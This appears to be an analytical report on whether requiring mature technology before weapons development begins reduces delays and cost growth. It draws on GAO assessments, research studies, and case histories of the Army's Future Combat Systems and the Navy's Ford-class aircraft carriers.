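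GAO selected programs mainly for their cost, so its rate may not hold for smaller ones. It also got the scores from questionnaires that the program offices filled in, and people who know a technology well can disagree about its score. In M-SHORAD Increment 3, the Army's program to develop a short-range missile to replace the Stinger, the program office rated some of the critical technologies as less mature than the contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, had reported. Officials could not say for certain why, but suggested that the contractors might have read the definitions more loosely, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* (2026). If the office had passed on the contractors' scores, GAO's figures would have shown the same hardware as more mature.

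Defenders of the pathway can also argue that a prototyping program is supposed to start with immature technology. Programs on the ordinary route also build and test prototypes of immature technology before Milestone B, and nobody counts that as a failure of the gate. The Department's policy partly supports this argument, because it allows programs to use the pathway to mature a capability faster before they move to another route. But the same policy reserves the pathway for capabilities mature enough to prototype or field within five years, and excludes programs that mainly develop technology.

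The programs' results weaken the argument. GAO found that nine programs that had entered the pathway since 2018 with several immature technologies made limited progress in maturing them. Some programs left the pathway without giving troops anything they could use. The problem is partly the label, because the Department is developing technology under a name that implies a weapon in five years, and planners elsewhere may count on that date.

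Two hypersonic missile programs with immature technology have delayed leaving the pathway by at least a year. The Navy's Conventional Prompt Strike got an extra year for prototyping because of problems in testing, then achieved its main objective with a successful flight test in April 2025. The Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile had cut its planned test flights from seven to five, and officials said it had effectively no margin left in its schedule, as Breaking Defense reported. A program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber has left the pathway for the ordinary route and expects to need seven more years to provide an initial capability. The total of 14 years would be longer than the average for major programs.

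### GAO's recommendation

GAO recommended that the Department change its policies for programs that combine several technologies and are meant to deliver quickly. These programs would start only with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The Department agreed. GAO listed the recommendation as open when it published the assessment in July 2026, which is normal for a new recommendation.

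It is hard to find somewhere else to do the separate development. GAO acknowledged that these programs have no other good way to get a technology ready for a weapon to adopt quickly, which is much the same funding gap it described in 1999. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Secretary of Defense told the Department's chief technology officer to lead an effort to get new technology from its innovation organizations to the troops faster. If that effort fails, a stricter entry rule could leave promising technologies without funding.

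The Department's November 2025 acquisition strategy would use technology maturation plans and lists of critical technologies to oversee rapid programs, which would have exposed the XM30's problem much earlier. It also suggests that readiness assessments of rapid prototyping programs could focus solely on integration (how the parts work together). That is sensible when each part already works, but it could leave the least mature parts without a score in a program that starts at level 5.

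A stricter rule would also conflict with how the Department budgets. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes a process that requires long-range funding commitments before anyone fully understands a program. The process rewards officials for "starting fast", because money they do not commit quickly may go to another program.

### Major programs since 2007

Programs that do go through Milestone B are harder to follow because GAO has changed what it measures. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), the fifth of its yearly assessments, judged programs on whether their technologies were mature when development started, whether the design was stable at the design review, and whether the manufacturing processes were under control when production started. It covered 62 systems worth more than $950 billion and concluded that several would go ahead without the knowledge they needed.

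GAO still used criteria of this kind when it assessed the 2015 portfolio. Seven of the 43 programs it examined had recently entered development, and none of the seven met all the criteria, according to Inside Defense's *GAO issues annual report on selected weapon programs*. Each had adopted some good practices, such as limiting development time, which GAO contrasted with others, such as fully maturing the technology before development begins.

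By 2026 GAO was scoring programs on a different set of practices, such as whether they plan a "minimum viable product", a first version with just enough capability to be useful, and whether they have a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the weapon that updates with live data. The 2026 assessment reports how often rapid programs went ahead with immature technology, but not how often major programs did.

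| GAO's assessment | Programs counted | What GAO counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 62 weapon systems | Programs going ahead without the needed knowledge of technology, design or production | "Several" |
| 2015 portfolio | 7 new to development | Programs meeting all of GAO's criteria | None |
| 2025 | 7 former rapid programs that began with immature technology | Programs ready for production or fielding at the end | None |
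| 2026 | 40 rapid programs, 2018 to 2025 | Programs that began with immature technology | 18 |

Across nearly two decades of these assessments, GAO kept finding programs that went ahead before they had the knowledge it considered necessary, including while the certification was in force. The results do not form a trend, since both the programs and the test change from row to row. None of them gives the share of major programs that entered development with every critical technology mature. The 2015 portfolio result comes closest, but a program could fail that test because it had skipped an engineering review. Those seven programs also entered development under a law that required only level 6, so they could have satisfied the law and still fallen short of GAO's standard.

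The same assessments do not show how much of the delay in major programs is due to immature technology. In the 2026 portfolio, 43 programs had delivered an initial capability, after an average of 132 months. Another 17 had not yet done so and expected to take 149 months on average. Some programs attributed their delays to immature technology, and others to faulty software or poor test results. To estimate the effect of maturity, researchers have compared programs that started with technology at different levels of maturity.

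### Schedule slippage in 28 NASA programs

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, used data on 28 NASA programs. They published a journal version of the study in 2008. For each program they calculated the slippage, which is the extra time it took as a percentage of the time planned at the start:

slippage = (final duration − planned duration) ÷ planned duration × 100

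They then grouped the programs by readiness at the start and averaged the slippage in each group. The last column of the table applies these averages to a hypothetical program with a 60-month plan.

| Readiness at start | Average slippage | Slippage on the fitted curve | Likely length of a 60-month plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 107 months |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 94 months |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 72 months |
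| 7 | 19% | 16% | 71 months |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 64 months |

The fitted curve gives expected slippage, as a fraction of planned duration, as 8.29 × *e*^(−0.56 × TRL). Each additional level therefore cuts expected slippage by about 43 percent. Dubos and his colleagues chose this type of curve partly because it falls more slowly at higher levels, so they assumed that the benefit shrinks steadily. The averages are more uneven. Slippage drops by 37 percentage points between levels 5 and 6 and by only one point between levels 6 and 7.

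That last comparison is too weak to establish that level 6 should be the legal threshold. It covered only about six programs at each level, so one badly delayed program could move an average by many points. All of them were also space programs, where even GAO accepts level 6.

Schedule slippage varied widely among programs at the same readiness level. The worst slippage at each level was about two and a half times the average, or roughly 220 percent at level 4 on the fitted curve. But at least one program at every level finished almost exactly on time. The researchers were surprised to find this at levels 4 and 5. They guessed that those programs had built generous margins into their plans, but they could not check. Low readiness thus seems to make a schedule unpredictable, and a program that allows for this can still finish on time.

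The curve explains 94 percent of the variation among five averages. Readiness explains less of the variation among the 28 individual programs, since programs at the same level differed widely. The researchers urged caution about the figure because the sample was so small.

Another problem is that a gate depends on the least mature critical technology, but this study scored each program by an average, weighted by each component's share of the budget and rounded down. Suppose a spacecraft spends 90 percent of its budget on components at level 8 and 10 percent on a sensor at level 3. Its average is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5, which rounds down to level 7. The researchers argued that components with a small share of the budget are either unimportant or already mature, and so unlikely to delay the program. That may often be true, but a cheap sensor can be essential and delay everything else.

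Averaging an ordinal scale does less harm in a forecast than in a gate, because the average may still be a rough guide to risk. But an official cannot use the study to predict how a program will fare with one immature technology among many mature ones, a common case at Milestone B. *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011), Edmund Conrow's reply in the same journal, also addressed the study's statistical modeling and its claims about readiness and schedule risk. Conrow later co-wrote a study of weapons.

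### Technology and design in weapon programs

Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012) applied a similar method to weapons in *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost*. They began with 128 systems from GAO's reports and removed ships, systems with less than three years of data, and those with too little information on maturity. They randomly chose 32 of the remaining 54, with eight each from the Army, Navy and Air Force and eight joint programs. Half of the weapons cost less than $10 million apiece. Seventeen of the programs were still in progress.

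In these preliminary results, programs that started with less mature technology had longer delays and more growth in unit cost by the design review. The chance that unit cost would grow by more than 1 percent rose from 20 percent to 60 percent as maturity fell. The fitted curves explained about 99 percent of the variation in both delay and cost. But as in the NASA study, the researchers had grouped the programs by maturity before fitting the curves, so the close fit is weak evidence of how accurately anyone could predict the outcome of a single program. The fit was looser when they followed the programs as far as early production, especially for cost, where the curve explained 84 percent of the variation. The researchers had not yet calculated margins of error, and they planned to add more programs.

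The published paper reached a different conclusion about cost. In *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015) found that during engineering and manufacturing development, programs with mature technology had less schedule slippage but no less cost growth, while programs with mature designs had less of both. In his dissertation of the same title, Katz measured technology maturity by readiness levels and design maturity by the share of engineering drawings finished and ready for release.

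The 2015 result deserves more weight than the preliminary one. Design plausibly matters more for cost because an unfinished design affects every part of the weapon, including the ordinary parts that no readiness assessment covers. If this is right, a gate based only on technology will miss much of what makes weapons expensive.

Immature technology can do harm that a study of cost growth would miss. When a program runs late and over budget, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, the Department generally buys fewer weapons, scales back what they do or accepts deficient ones. If engineers replace a difficult sensor with a simpler one, the program may stay close to its cost estimate and be counted as a success, even though the troops get less than they were promised. Delay also adds to spending outside the program. GAO notes that the Department spends billions of dollars to keep tankers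 40 or 50 years old flying because their replacements are late.

### Does immature technology cause the delays?

The studies show that programs starting with less mature technology tend to fall further behind schedule. This could happen even if maturity had no effect. Ambitious programs are more likely to need new technology, but also to have complicated software, shifting requirements and inexperienced suppliers, any of which could delay them.

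A hypothetical example shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose ambitious programs always slip by 60 percent and modest ones by 10 percent, however mature their technology is. Suppose also that eight of ten immature programs are ambitious, but only two of ten mature programs are.

| Group | Calculation | Average slippage |
|---|---|---|
| Immature programs | (8 × 60% + 2 × 10%) ÷ 10 | 50% |
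| Mature programs | (2 × 60% + 8 × 10%) ÷ 10 | 20% |

In this example, no program would have finished closer to its planned date by maturing its technology first, even though the 30-point gap looks like strong support for a readiness gate. To detect the error, a researcher would have to compare ambitious programs only with other ambitious programs, and 28 or 32 programs spread over several levels of maturity are too few to do this well. The F-15EX and the XM30 differ in ambition as well as in readiness, so comparing them has the same weakness.

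Still, part of the effect is probably real. A program cannot finish a weapon until every technology it needs works, unless it drops the ones that don't. GAO has found that raising a technology by even one level can take several years and gets harder as the technology nears maturity, as Breaking Defense noted in its account of the new Army missile. A plan that allows one year for such a step will probably slip, even if the rest of the program is modest. GAO's 1999 comparison of technologies within the Comanche helicopter program also supports this view.

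The studies do not establish whether weapons would arrive sooner with a gate because, like the company figures in GAO's 1999 audit, they leave out any years spent maturing technology before the official start. They are better evidence that mature technology makes the delivery date more predictable.

Congress may have created a better test when it loosened the Milestone B rule in December 2024. Researchers could compare similar programs approved just before and just after the change, and so rely less on comparing ambitious programs with modest ones. They will have to wait for results, because major programs take so long to deliver. They will also have to separate the effect of the change from that of the Department's 2025 reforms, which began less than a year later.

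## Future Combat Systems began before its technology was ready

In May 2003 the Department of Defense let the Army start full development of Future Combat Systems, a planned family of networked vehicles, drones, robots and sensors. Only seven of the program's 31 critical technologies had reached level 6, and the officials who approved the start knew this. The Department cancelled the program in 2009. Its history shows how immature technology can delay the designs that depend on it.

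Future Combat Systems was the largest and most ambitious program the Army had ever planned, according to RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012). The Army's acquisition chief had asked RAND, a research organization, to study the program after its cancellation.

The Army wanted brigades that could reach any part of the world within 96 hours, because it had struggled to move its heavy vehicles to the Balkan wars of the 1990s. It planned 18 kinds of equipment, including eight kinds of manned vehicle, and each brigade would need 690 of these machines. The manned vehicles would weigh about 20 tons so that a C-130 transport plane could carry them. At that weight they could not have the armor of a heavy tank, so their crews would rely on a wireless network to locate the enemy and would shoot first from a distance.

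### What officials knew when they approved it

GAO's *Issues Facing the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2003) lists the technologies' scores from just before approval. Seven were at level 6, ten were between levels 5 and 6, ten were at level 5, and four were lower. Independent reviewers confirmed the scores. GAO praised the assessment as transparent and "a clear confrontation of technical challenges".

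The reviewers nevertheless concluded that the scores supported starting development in May 2003 and that the plans to reduce the risks were reasonable. The Department's research office agreed "with caution" and asked for detailed plans for the other 24 technologies. The law requiring level 6 did not yet exist, so the program did not need a waiver.

The Department's acquisition chief approved the program on May 17, 2003, with conditions. The Army had to complete 14 tasks and go through a second full Milestone B review in November 2004 before it could continue development or build prototypes.

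The Army's argument that the program was urgent came from its chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, who wanted the first brigade to be operational by 2011. GAO accepted that doing nothing was not an option given the Army's goals, and found some of the arguments for proceeding compelling.

The Army also planned to keep developing the immature technologies after approval and to add each one to the design when it was ready. If one failed, the Army would ask users to change the requirement and would try again in a later phase. Since the brigade would fight as a network, a fault in one system would not necessarily ruin the rest.

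That reasoning works for a drone or a robot, which a brigade can do without, but not for the network, because every lightly armored vehicle depended on it for protection. GAO warned that the brigade would lose both firepower and protection if the network fell below a certain level of capability, which nobody had yet defined.

GAO suggested lower-risk ways to proceed. The Army could mature the key technologies first, or run demonstrations of the hardest ones, such as the network, before Milestone B. Either option would delay the first brigade. The Army could also approve the overall design and let each system enter development when its own technology was ready, though this would make it harder to keep the systems compatible.

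The second review, which checked whether the program had met its conditions, did little to restrain it. By then the Army had divided the 31 technologies into 55 narrower ones. An independent team found 13 of the 55 at level 6 but reported no "show-stoppers". The Army had already expanded the program four months before the review, when it extended the schedule by four years and restored five systems it had put off for lack of money.

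### Six years of scores

The table combines the Army's scores, as GAO reported them, with those of the independent teams, from RAND.

| Date | Whose scores | Technologies listed | At level 6 or higher | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2003 | Army, confirmed by independent reviewers | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| Autumn 2004 | Independent team | 55 | 13 | 24% |
| August 2006 | Army | 46 | 35 | 76% |
| July 2007 | Army | 44 | 32 | 73% |
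| January 2009 | Army | 44 | 40 | 91% |
| May 2009 | Independent team | 44 | 36 | 82% |

In a later recount for 2003 that used the narrower definitions, GAO listed 10 of 52 technologies at level 6 and none at level 7, the standard it recommends. By January 2009, the Army rated three technologies at level 7 or higher.

The program made real progress, but the table overstates it. Ten technologies had left the list by 2009, and the Army had merged two others. Some removals were sensible because the technology had proved too heavy or too expensive, or no longer mattered to the main requirements. But nine of the ten had been below level 6 in 2004. If all ten had stayed on the list at their last scores, the May 2009 result would have been 37 of 54, or 69 percent.

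The two sets of scores also differ because the program office rated technologies more generously than the independent team did. In 2009 the independent team still put eight technologies at level 5, though the program office had put all eight at level 6 a year earlier. RAND's interviews suggest that this was partly because it was sometimes unclear what evidence the independent team required for a given score.

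### Active protection and armor

An active protection system detects an incoming rocket and destroys it before it hits the vehicle. The independent team scored this technology at level 6 in 2004. The Army then chose a newer, less mature design, and the score fell to 4.5 in 2005.

In late 2008 the Army demonstrated a short-range version, intended to stop weapons such as rocket-propelled grenades, and declared that it had reached level 6. The original requirement also covered long-range antitank missiles, but GAO found that the Army had put off demonstrating that ability until 2011 or 2012, so the technology was at level 6 only for the short-range part of the requirement.

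The vehicles' armor, which had to stop whatever got past this system, was not ready either. The Army planned to develop the armor in four stages. It would use the first only on prototypes. The second would not reach level 5 until fiscal 2011, and the Army's engineers expected it to be too heavy. The third, for the first production vehicles, would reach level 6 in 2012, a year before the planned production decision.

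Engineers therefore had to design the vehicles without knowing what the active protection system could stop or how much the armor would weigh. The vehicles' weight rose by at least 50 percent during development, according to RAND, although the Army never officially dropped the requirement that a C-130 be able to carry them. The preliminary design review for the whole program, planned for about 18 months after approval, slipped to May 2009.

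One vehicle, a self-propelled cannon, was about five years ahead of the others because Congress had ordered the Army to field it early. The Army planned to build 18 cannons before the armor, active protection system and radios were fully mature. GAO reported that none of the 18 would meet the minimum requirements or be fit to send to war, so the Army would use them for training. Any other use might require costly rework.

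### The radio network

The brigade's radios had to pass messages from vehicle to vehicle without fixed towers or cables. A separate program, the Joint Tactical Radio System, was developing the radios, so the managers of Future Combat Systems depended on technology they did not control. Of the eight technologies still at level 5 in 2009, four belonged to outside radio programs.

A network of this kind slows down as more radios join. Tests had used only 30 nodes (connection points), while GAO said a brigade might need as many as 5,000. RAND used a figure of 81 for a full brigade, but tests had not reached that either.

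Scientists had no theory of how much information such a network could carry. In 2006, three years after Milestone B, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research, started a program to find those basic limits. The network's protocols (the rules for passing messages between radios) had already scored level 5, but that score could not show whether a brigade-sized network was possible.

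In tests in 2009 and 2010, the vehicle radios had trouble forming a network, moved data slowly and failed to deliver many messages. RAND concluded that these results would have made it hard to raise the radio technologies above level 5 even in 2011. Production was due to start in 2013, but Army officials had told GAO that the radios and network would not fully meet the program's requirements until about 2017 or 2018, even with extra money and complete success.

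This delay affected the vehicles because the Army had given them less armor and relied on the network to warn their crews. The first large test of the network was planned for fiscal 2012, after engineers had settled the vehicle designs. If the network failed to give crews enough warning, the vehicles would need the armor that engineers had deliberately left out. Soldiers also could not fully work out their tactics. They used substitutes for the handheld radio in all three field tests of early equipment in 2008, and participants told GAO that the substitutes limited what they could try.

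### The money spent and the equipment that survived

The program's estimated cost rose from $92 billion at the start to $159 billion in early 2009, enough to equip only a third of the Army's active forces. Some of the increase came from the systems the Army restored in 2004. The Army had set aside about $22 billion for fiscal 2004 to 2009. By March 2009 it had spent about 60 percent of the development budget, and the most expensive development work was still to come.

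All eight manned vehicles ended with the program, although five prototypes of the cannon had been built. The Army tried to give some of the smaller equipment to its infantry brigades, but GAO told Congress in 2011 that the Army had stopped in early production because of test results. A small ground robot was still in limited production when RAND completed its study. RAND thought the program's hundreds of engineering studies could help later designers. The Army's next attempt at a combat vehicle was due to begin technology development in April 2011, and the Army is still working on a later one, the XM30.

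### Other causes of the failure

The technology was immature partly because of what the Army had asked for. Its leaders treated it as a fixed requirement that the manned vehicles weigh less than 20 tons and fit in a C-130. RAND found that air transport and real-time battlefield intelligence, the two most important capabilities, had the weakest technical basis. The Army ran wargames to find problems in its ideas but came to treat the results as proof that the ideas worked. In 2001 it halved the time for writing the requirements. It did not analyze the feasibility of most of them until after Milestone B, and by then its leaders had promised so much in public that they found it hard to back down.

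The requirements also failed to keep up with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Roadside bombs became a major threat there, but most later changes to the vehicles' protection requirements were unrelated to this threat. The Army eventually ordered V-shaped hulls, which deflect a blast from below, without going through its formal requirements process.

The number of systems made each of these problems harder to fix. When the Army cancelled one drone in 2007, a smaller drone had to take over its job of marking targets and needed more fuel, which made it heavier for the soldier who carried it. A mine-clearing robot had also relied on the cancelled drone to scout ahead, because the robot could travel at only six kilometers per hour while searching for mines. By 2009 the software estimate had more than tripled, to over 100 million lines of code.

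The contract gave Boeing an unusual role as "lead systems integrator", helping the Army define requirements, choose suppliers and manage the whole program. Boeing could earn a fee of up to 15 percent of its allowable costs. Much of the incentive fee depended on completing events such as design reviews, and Boeing could earn more than 80 percent of the total fee by the critical design review in 2011. This left the Army little to withhold if the equipment later performed badly. Boeing earned every incentive payment available before the 2009 restructuring.

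RAND nonetheless judged that Boeing had generally met expectations. The Army still controlled the brigade's organization, tactics, and many detailed requirements, so it could not fairly hold Boeing responsible for the brigade's performance. The contract probably made the program harder to correct, but it did not create the gap between the requirements and the technology.

### How much a strict gate would have prevented

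A strict level 6 rule would have stopped the program in May 2003. At the pace the technologies actually matured, the rule would still have blocked it six years later, when the independent team rated eight of them at level 5. GAO wrote in 2009 that, even on the Army's more optimistic forecast, the program would only then reach the stage that law and policy require for starting development.

The gate would have prevented much of the waste in designing eight vehicles around armor and radios that did not exist. It would not have saved the money spent on developing the technologies, because the Army would have had to spend it before approval. The technologies might also have matured more slowly outside a weapon program, because the Department provides so little money for that work. Alternatively, the delay might have pushed the Army to admit each system when it was ready, as GAO suggested, which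 would have let the simpler equipment go ahead without the network.

A gate is much less likely to have produced the brigade the Army wanted. Readiness scores do not measure whether a 20-ton vehicle is a sensible requirement or whether planners have foreseen roadside bombs. They could have exposed the network's weakness only if assessors had insisted that a relevant environment include close to a brigade's worth of radios. Program managers under pressure to pass could also have removed difficult technologies from the list sooner.

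The rule would also have needed an official willing to enforce it. The 2003 assessment had already identified the problem, and the Department approved the program anyway because it accepted the Army's plans to solve it later. The law Congress passed afterward allowed waivers, and the Army could have made a plausible case for one. A gate with a waiver might only have made the Department explain its decision to Congress, whereas one without exceptions would probably have prevented most of the spending on vehicle design.

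## Ford-class carriers were built while their equipment was still being developed

When the US Navy signed the main construction contract for the aircraft carrier USS *Gerald R. Ford* in September 2008, the ship's catapults, arresting gear, weapons elevators and radar were at technology readiness level 5 or 6. Unlike the Army's Future Combat Systems, which ended before most of its vehicles existed, the *Ford* was built, and shipyard workers assembled the hull while engineers elsewhere were still redesigning the equipment that had to go inside. The ship has since deployed twice, but its operational testing will not end until more than ten years after delivery.

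### The new equipment

A carrier's catapults accelerate aircraft to flying speed, and its arresting gear stops them when they land. The older Nimitz-class carriers use steam catapults, while the *Ford*'s use a moving magnetic field, which puts less stress on the aircraft. Software controls the *Ford*'s arresting gear. Its weapons elevators, which lift bombs and missiles to the flight deck, also use magnetic fields instead of cables, a technology that nobody had used before in any application. The dual-band radar combines a volume search radar, for distant targets and air traffic control, with a multifunction radar that scans the horizon and communicates with missiles.

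The table gives the scores for this equipment from GAO's *Ford-Class Carriers* (2013). The equipment makes up five of the ship's 13 critical technologies, counting the two radars separately. The last column shows when the Navy then expected each system to meet its reliability requirement.

| Equipment | Level at the 2008 contract | Level in 2013, shortly before launch | Reliable by (2013 forecast) |
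|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic catapults | 6 | 6 | 2032 |
| Advanced arresting gear | 5 | 6 | 2027 |
| Weapons elevators | 5 | 6 | No date |
| Volume search radar | 5 | 6 | No date |
| Multifunction radar | 6 | 7 | No date |

The Navy expected the catapults, arresting gear and elevators to reach level 7 in fiscal 2014, and the volume search radar in fiscal 2017. But the shipyard delivered the *Ford* in 2017 with the arresting gear still in development testing. Around that time, the Department of Defense's independent weapons testers (DOT&E) called the reliability of the ship's critical subsystems "poor or unknown" in *CVN 78 Gerald R Ford Class Nuclear Aircraft*. Readiness levels do not cover reliability, as GAO pointed out, so a system can reach level 6 or 7 and still break down too often to be useful in a war.

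### Everything on the first ship

In 1998 the Navy planned to spread the new technology over three ships, beginning with the last Nimitz-class carrier. In 2002 the Department decided to put all of it on the first ship of the new class. The Navy raised its planned development budget from $2.3 billion to $4.3 billion to support the change.

The Navy wanted the new class to fly 25 percent more sorties (flights by individual aircraft) than a Nimitz-class carrier, with at least 500 fewer crew positions. The benefits depended partly on the equipment arriving together. The dual-band radar, for instance, allowed a smaller command tower (the "island"), leaving more deck space to move aircraft. Introducing the equipment gradually would have meant redesigning parts of the ship each time.

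The Navy had earlier planned to install that radar on the last Nimitz-class carrier, but found that it would not be ready and had to redesign the island for older radars. It then designed the *Ford*'s island around the same radar, again with no easy way to switch to another.

The case for the immature equipment rested mainly on the sortie rate, because that equipment would save fewer crew posts than the mature equipment. According to figures GAO published in August 2007, the catapults, arresting gear and radar would together save 101 posts, and the elevators a little over 20. The nuclear power plant and the desalination system, both mature well before the 2008 contract, would save 220.

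### How concurrency causes rework

Concurrency means building a product while its parts are still being developed. It causes trouble on a ship because designers have to reserve space, weight, electricity and cooling for equipment that nobody has finished designing. The *Ford*'s design had 423 zones, and a change in one had to be repeated in every zone that depended on it. The catapults affected 48 zones and the elevators 68.

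The contractor first arranged the catapults' components to keep the weight down. The Navy then defined what the ship had to survive in battle, so the contractor moved the components apart and connected them with more cable. This put the catapults over their weight limit, and designers had to offset the excess weight elsewhere on the ship.

Meanwhile, the yard had begun fabrication in 2005. By the time the Navy signed the construction contract, the shipbuilder had finished 76 percent of its computer model of the ship and had begun building at least a quarter of the structural units.

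Engineers then found faults during tests on land. Between 2008 and 2013, the planned end of land testing slipped by about two and a half years for the arresting gear, nearly three for the catapults and four and a half for the volume search radar. The ship's delivery date slipped by only five months, because the Navy chose not to slow construction. Each delay in testing meant more of the ship was already built when engineers discovered what they had to change.

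Late changes are expensive because work takes longer once a ship is assembled. Under shipbuilders' "1-3-8" rule, a job that takes one hour in a workshop takes three once the steel is welded into a block and eight after the block joins the ship. If a fault in the arresting gear required new pipework and cabling, a job of 500 hours in the workshop would take about 4,000 on the ship. Workers may also have to remove finished work to reach the area they need to change. On the *Ford*, they cut open closed areas to load radar equipment that had arrived late.

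The budget for the catapults, arresting gear and radar rose from $595 million in fiscal 2008 to $1.4 billion in fiscal 2014. Over the same period, the whole ship's budget grew from $10.5 billion to $12.8 billion. Up to June 2012, the critical technologies accounted for 38 percent of the growth, and the shipbuilder's design and construction work for 54 percent.

The catapults, arresting gear and radar caused only some of the yard's problems. Suppliers were late with new valves for the ship's piping because they had too little experience developing and making such valves for Navy ships. A lighter steel that had scored level 8 in 2008 warped and flexed when workers built decks from thin plates of it. The Navy had tested the steel thoroughly, but the yard had little experience building with plates that thin.

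### The arresting gear, from 2005 to 2018

The arresting gear shows how far apart the two schedules could drift.

| Year | Arresting gear | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Development is to cost $172 million, with tests ending in fiscal 2009 | Fabrication begins |
| 2007 | A design review runs five months late, and new shock and vibration requirements force a redesign | Design is about two-thirds complete |
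| 2008 | Level 5, with land tests to end in fiscal 2012 | Construction contract |
| 2013 | Level 6, with land tests to end in fiscal 2015 | Launch approaches |
| 2015 | Development spending reaches $743.5 million | Construction continues |
| 2017 | Tests are due to continue through fiscal 2018 | Delivery |

The shipbuilder had planned to install the arresting gear before laying the flight deck over it. In 2007 GAO warned that if the gear came late, workers would have to lower it through a hole in the deck and weld the deck back together. The Navy thought it could stay on schedule by delivering the gear in pieces and compressing the tests, which left less time to fix any faults the tests revealed.

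Engineers then found deficiencies in five major components and in the software. They had to redesign and remanufacture the "water twisters", which absorb the energy of a landing aircraft. By 2013, the shipyard planned to install the gear piece by piece, partly through a hole cut in the flight deck. This change had disrupted work on nearby ducts and cables. The Navy still expected to install the complete system before land testing finished.

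In 2015, the development cost of the Advanced Arresting Gear was more than four times the original plan. The DoD Inspector General's *Advanced Arresting Gear Program Exceeded Cost and Schedule Baselines* (2016) concluded that the Navy had chosen a technology "not sufficiently mature for the planned use". Ten years after full development began, the Navy could not show that the gear was safe and capable enough to test on a carrier. The Navy accepted that the program was late and over budget but denied that its failure to update the test plan had made these problems worse, according to Defense News' *Pentagon finds Navy mismanaged arresting gear program* (2016).

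### Why a single gate suits ships badly

The carrier program passed Milestone B in 2004, nearly two years before the law required a technology certification. A certification might not have covered the arresting gear, because the Navy developed it in a separate program. That program reached the cost threshold for a major program only because of its overruns. A gate for the carrier would have had to cover both the ship and the equipment that other offices were developing.

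Aircraft makers build several test aircraft before they start production, but no navy builds a carrier only for testing, so the lead ship is also the prototype. Tests on land in 2013 used one catapult with four generators, while the *Ford* has four catapults and 12 generators that share a power connection. Nobody could test that whole arrangement until it was on the ship. Engineers could still have finished testing the individual systems on land first, and GAO recommends that each technology on a ship reach level 7 before the main construction contract.

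But by then there is already strong pressure to continue. The Navy had received almost $3.7 billion in advance funding for the *Ford* by 2007. The law required 11 operational carriers, and Congress had to let the Navy operate with 10 between the retirement of the USS *Enterprise* and the *Ford*'s entry into service. Any delay to the new ship would prolong that gap. The Navy did postpone the construction contract by a year in 2006 to pay for other priorities. GAO thought the catapults would probably have missed their installation date without that extra year.

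Once the hull was well advanced, even a disappointing test gave the Navy little reason to change its plans. In 2013 the Department argued that 91 percent of the planned development money had been spent and that finishing the existing design was the cheapest option. The money already spent was a poor reason to continue, but the Department was probably right about the remaining costs, because fitting older equipment would have meant redesigning a ship that was more than half built. A gate at that stage could have delayed the *Ford* but could hardly have led to a cheaper alternative.

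The same argument was much weaker for the second ship, the USS *John F. Kennedy*. GAO recommended delaying its main construction contract until the catapults, arresting gear and radar had finished their land tests. The yard could have kept building parts of the ship under an existing contract, and the Navy estimated the extra cost at $5 million to $10 million. The Department rejected the recommendation. Four years later, GAO's *Ford-Class Aircraft Carrier* (2017) found that the cost estimate for the *Kennedy* still did not account for the problems on the *Ford*.

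Several smaller gates would suit a ship better than one large one. Officials could require each system to pass its tests before the yard closed the compartments around it. Equipment deep in the hull or spread through many zones would have the earliest deadlines. When a system failed, officials would need to be willing to leave its compartments open and perhaps keep workers waiting.

### What the tests have found

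In 2013, the Navy objected that GAO was exaggerating the risk. By then, the catapults had launched aircraft 134 times and test weights 2,324 times, and had worked across their full range. The Navy expected any further changes to affect only the systems themselves, not the ship around them. It also argued that the *Ford* could tolerate some failures because it had four catapults and several elevators.

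The equipment worked, as the Navy had said it would. During a 262-day deployment that ended in January 2024, the ship carried out 8,725 launches and as many landings, according to Army Recognition's *Next gen U.S. carriers Ford class push forward*. That is about 33 of each per day. But the crew still relied on off-ship technicians for help with the catapults, the arresting gear and several elevators, so the promised reduction in crew size seems less complete.

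Reliability has been much worse than the Navy promised. The arresting gear is supposed to average 16,500 landings between failures, but in testing after delivery it averaged roughly 450. At 33 landings a day, it would fail about every two weeks instead of every 500 days.

The gap matters most in a surge. If a carrier has to handle 150 landings a day for four days, or 600 in all, and failures occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of having no failures is *e*^(−600/450), or about 26 percent. At the required reliability, it would be *e*^(−600/16,500), or about 96 percent. A failure would not necessarily stop all landings, but repairs would take time when the ship had the least to spare.

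Nobody has yet shown whether the *Ford* can reach its required sortie rate. DOT&E thought the ship was unlikely to reach it, and criticized the requirement for assuming fair weather, unlimited visibility and no equipment failures. The Navy had expected to hold a live demonstration in fiscal 2025, but the ship's deployments interfered (Shepherd, 2025, *Navy considering multiple timeline options for further CVN-78 testing*).

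### The carriers in 2026

The *Ford* began its second deployment in June 2025 and took part in operations against Iran in early 2026. Navy officials expect its sortie rate to beat that of the Nimitz class, according to Fabey in *Navy League*. But the independent testers warn in their latest annual report, quoted in the blog essay *The Ford Class Reckoning* (2026), that the reliability of the catapults and arresting gear "continues to adversely affect sortie generation and flight operations". The Navy has moved the planned end of operational testing from March 2025 to February 2028, and GAO cautions that faults found so late could require costly changes to carriers already in service.

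Only the *Ford* received the full dual-band radar, according to TWZ's *USS Gerald R. Ford Was Still Struggling With Its Dual Band Radar*. In 2010 the Navy removed the volume search radar from its Zumwalt-class destroyers to save money, which left the carrier program to finish developing it.

The *Kennedy* has had trouble with some of the same equipment. In its 2026 assessment, GAO reported that the ship's delivery had slipped by almost two years, to March 2027, because of problems with an elevator subsystem and a landing subsystem. The ship's cost has risen by more than $1.5 billion since 2021. Officials said its design changed during construction partly because immature technologies were installed.

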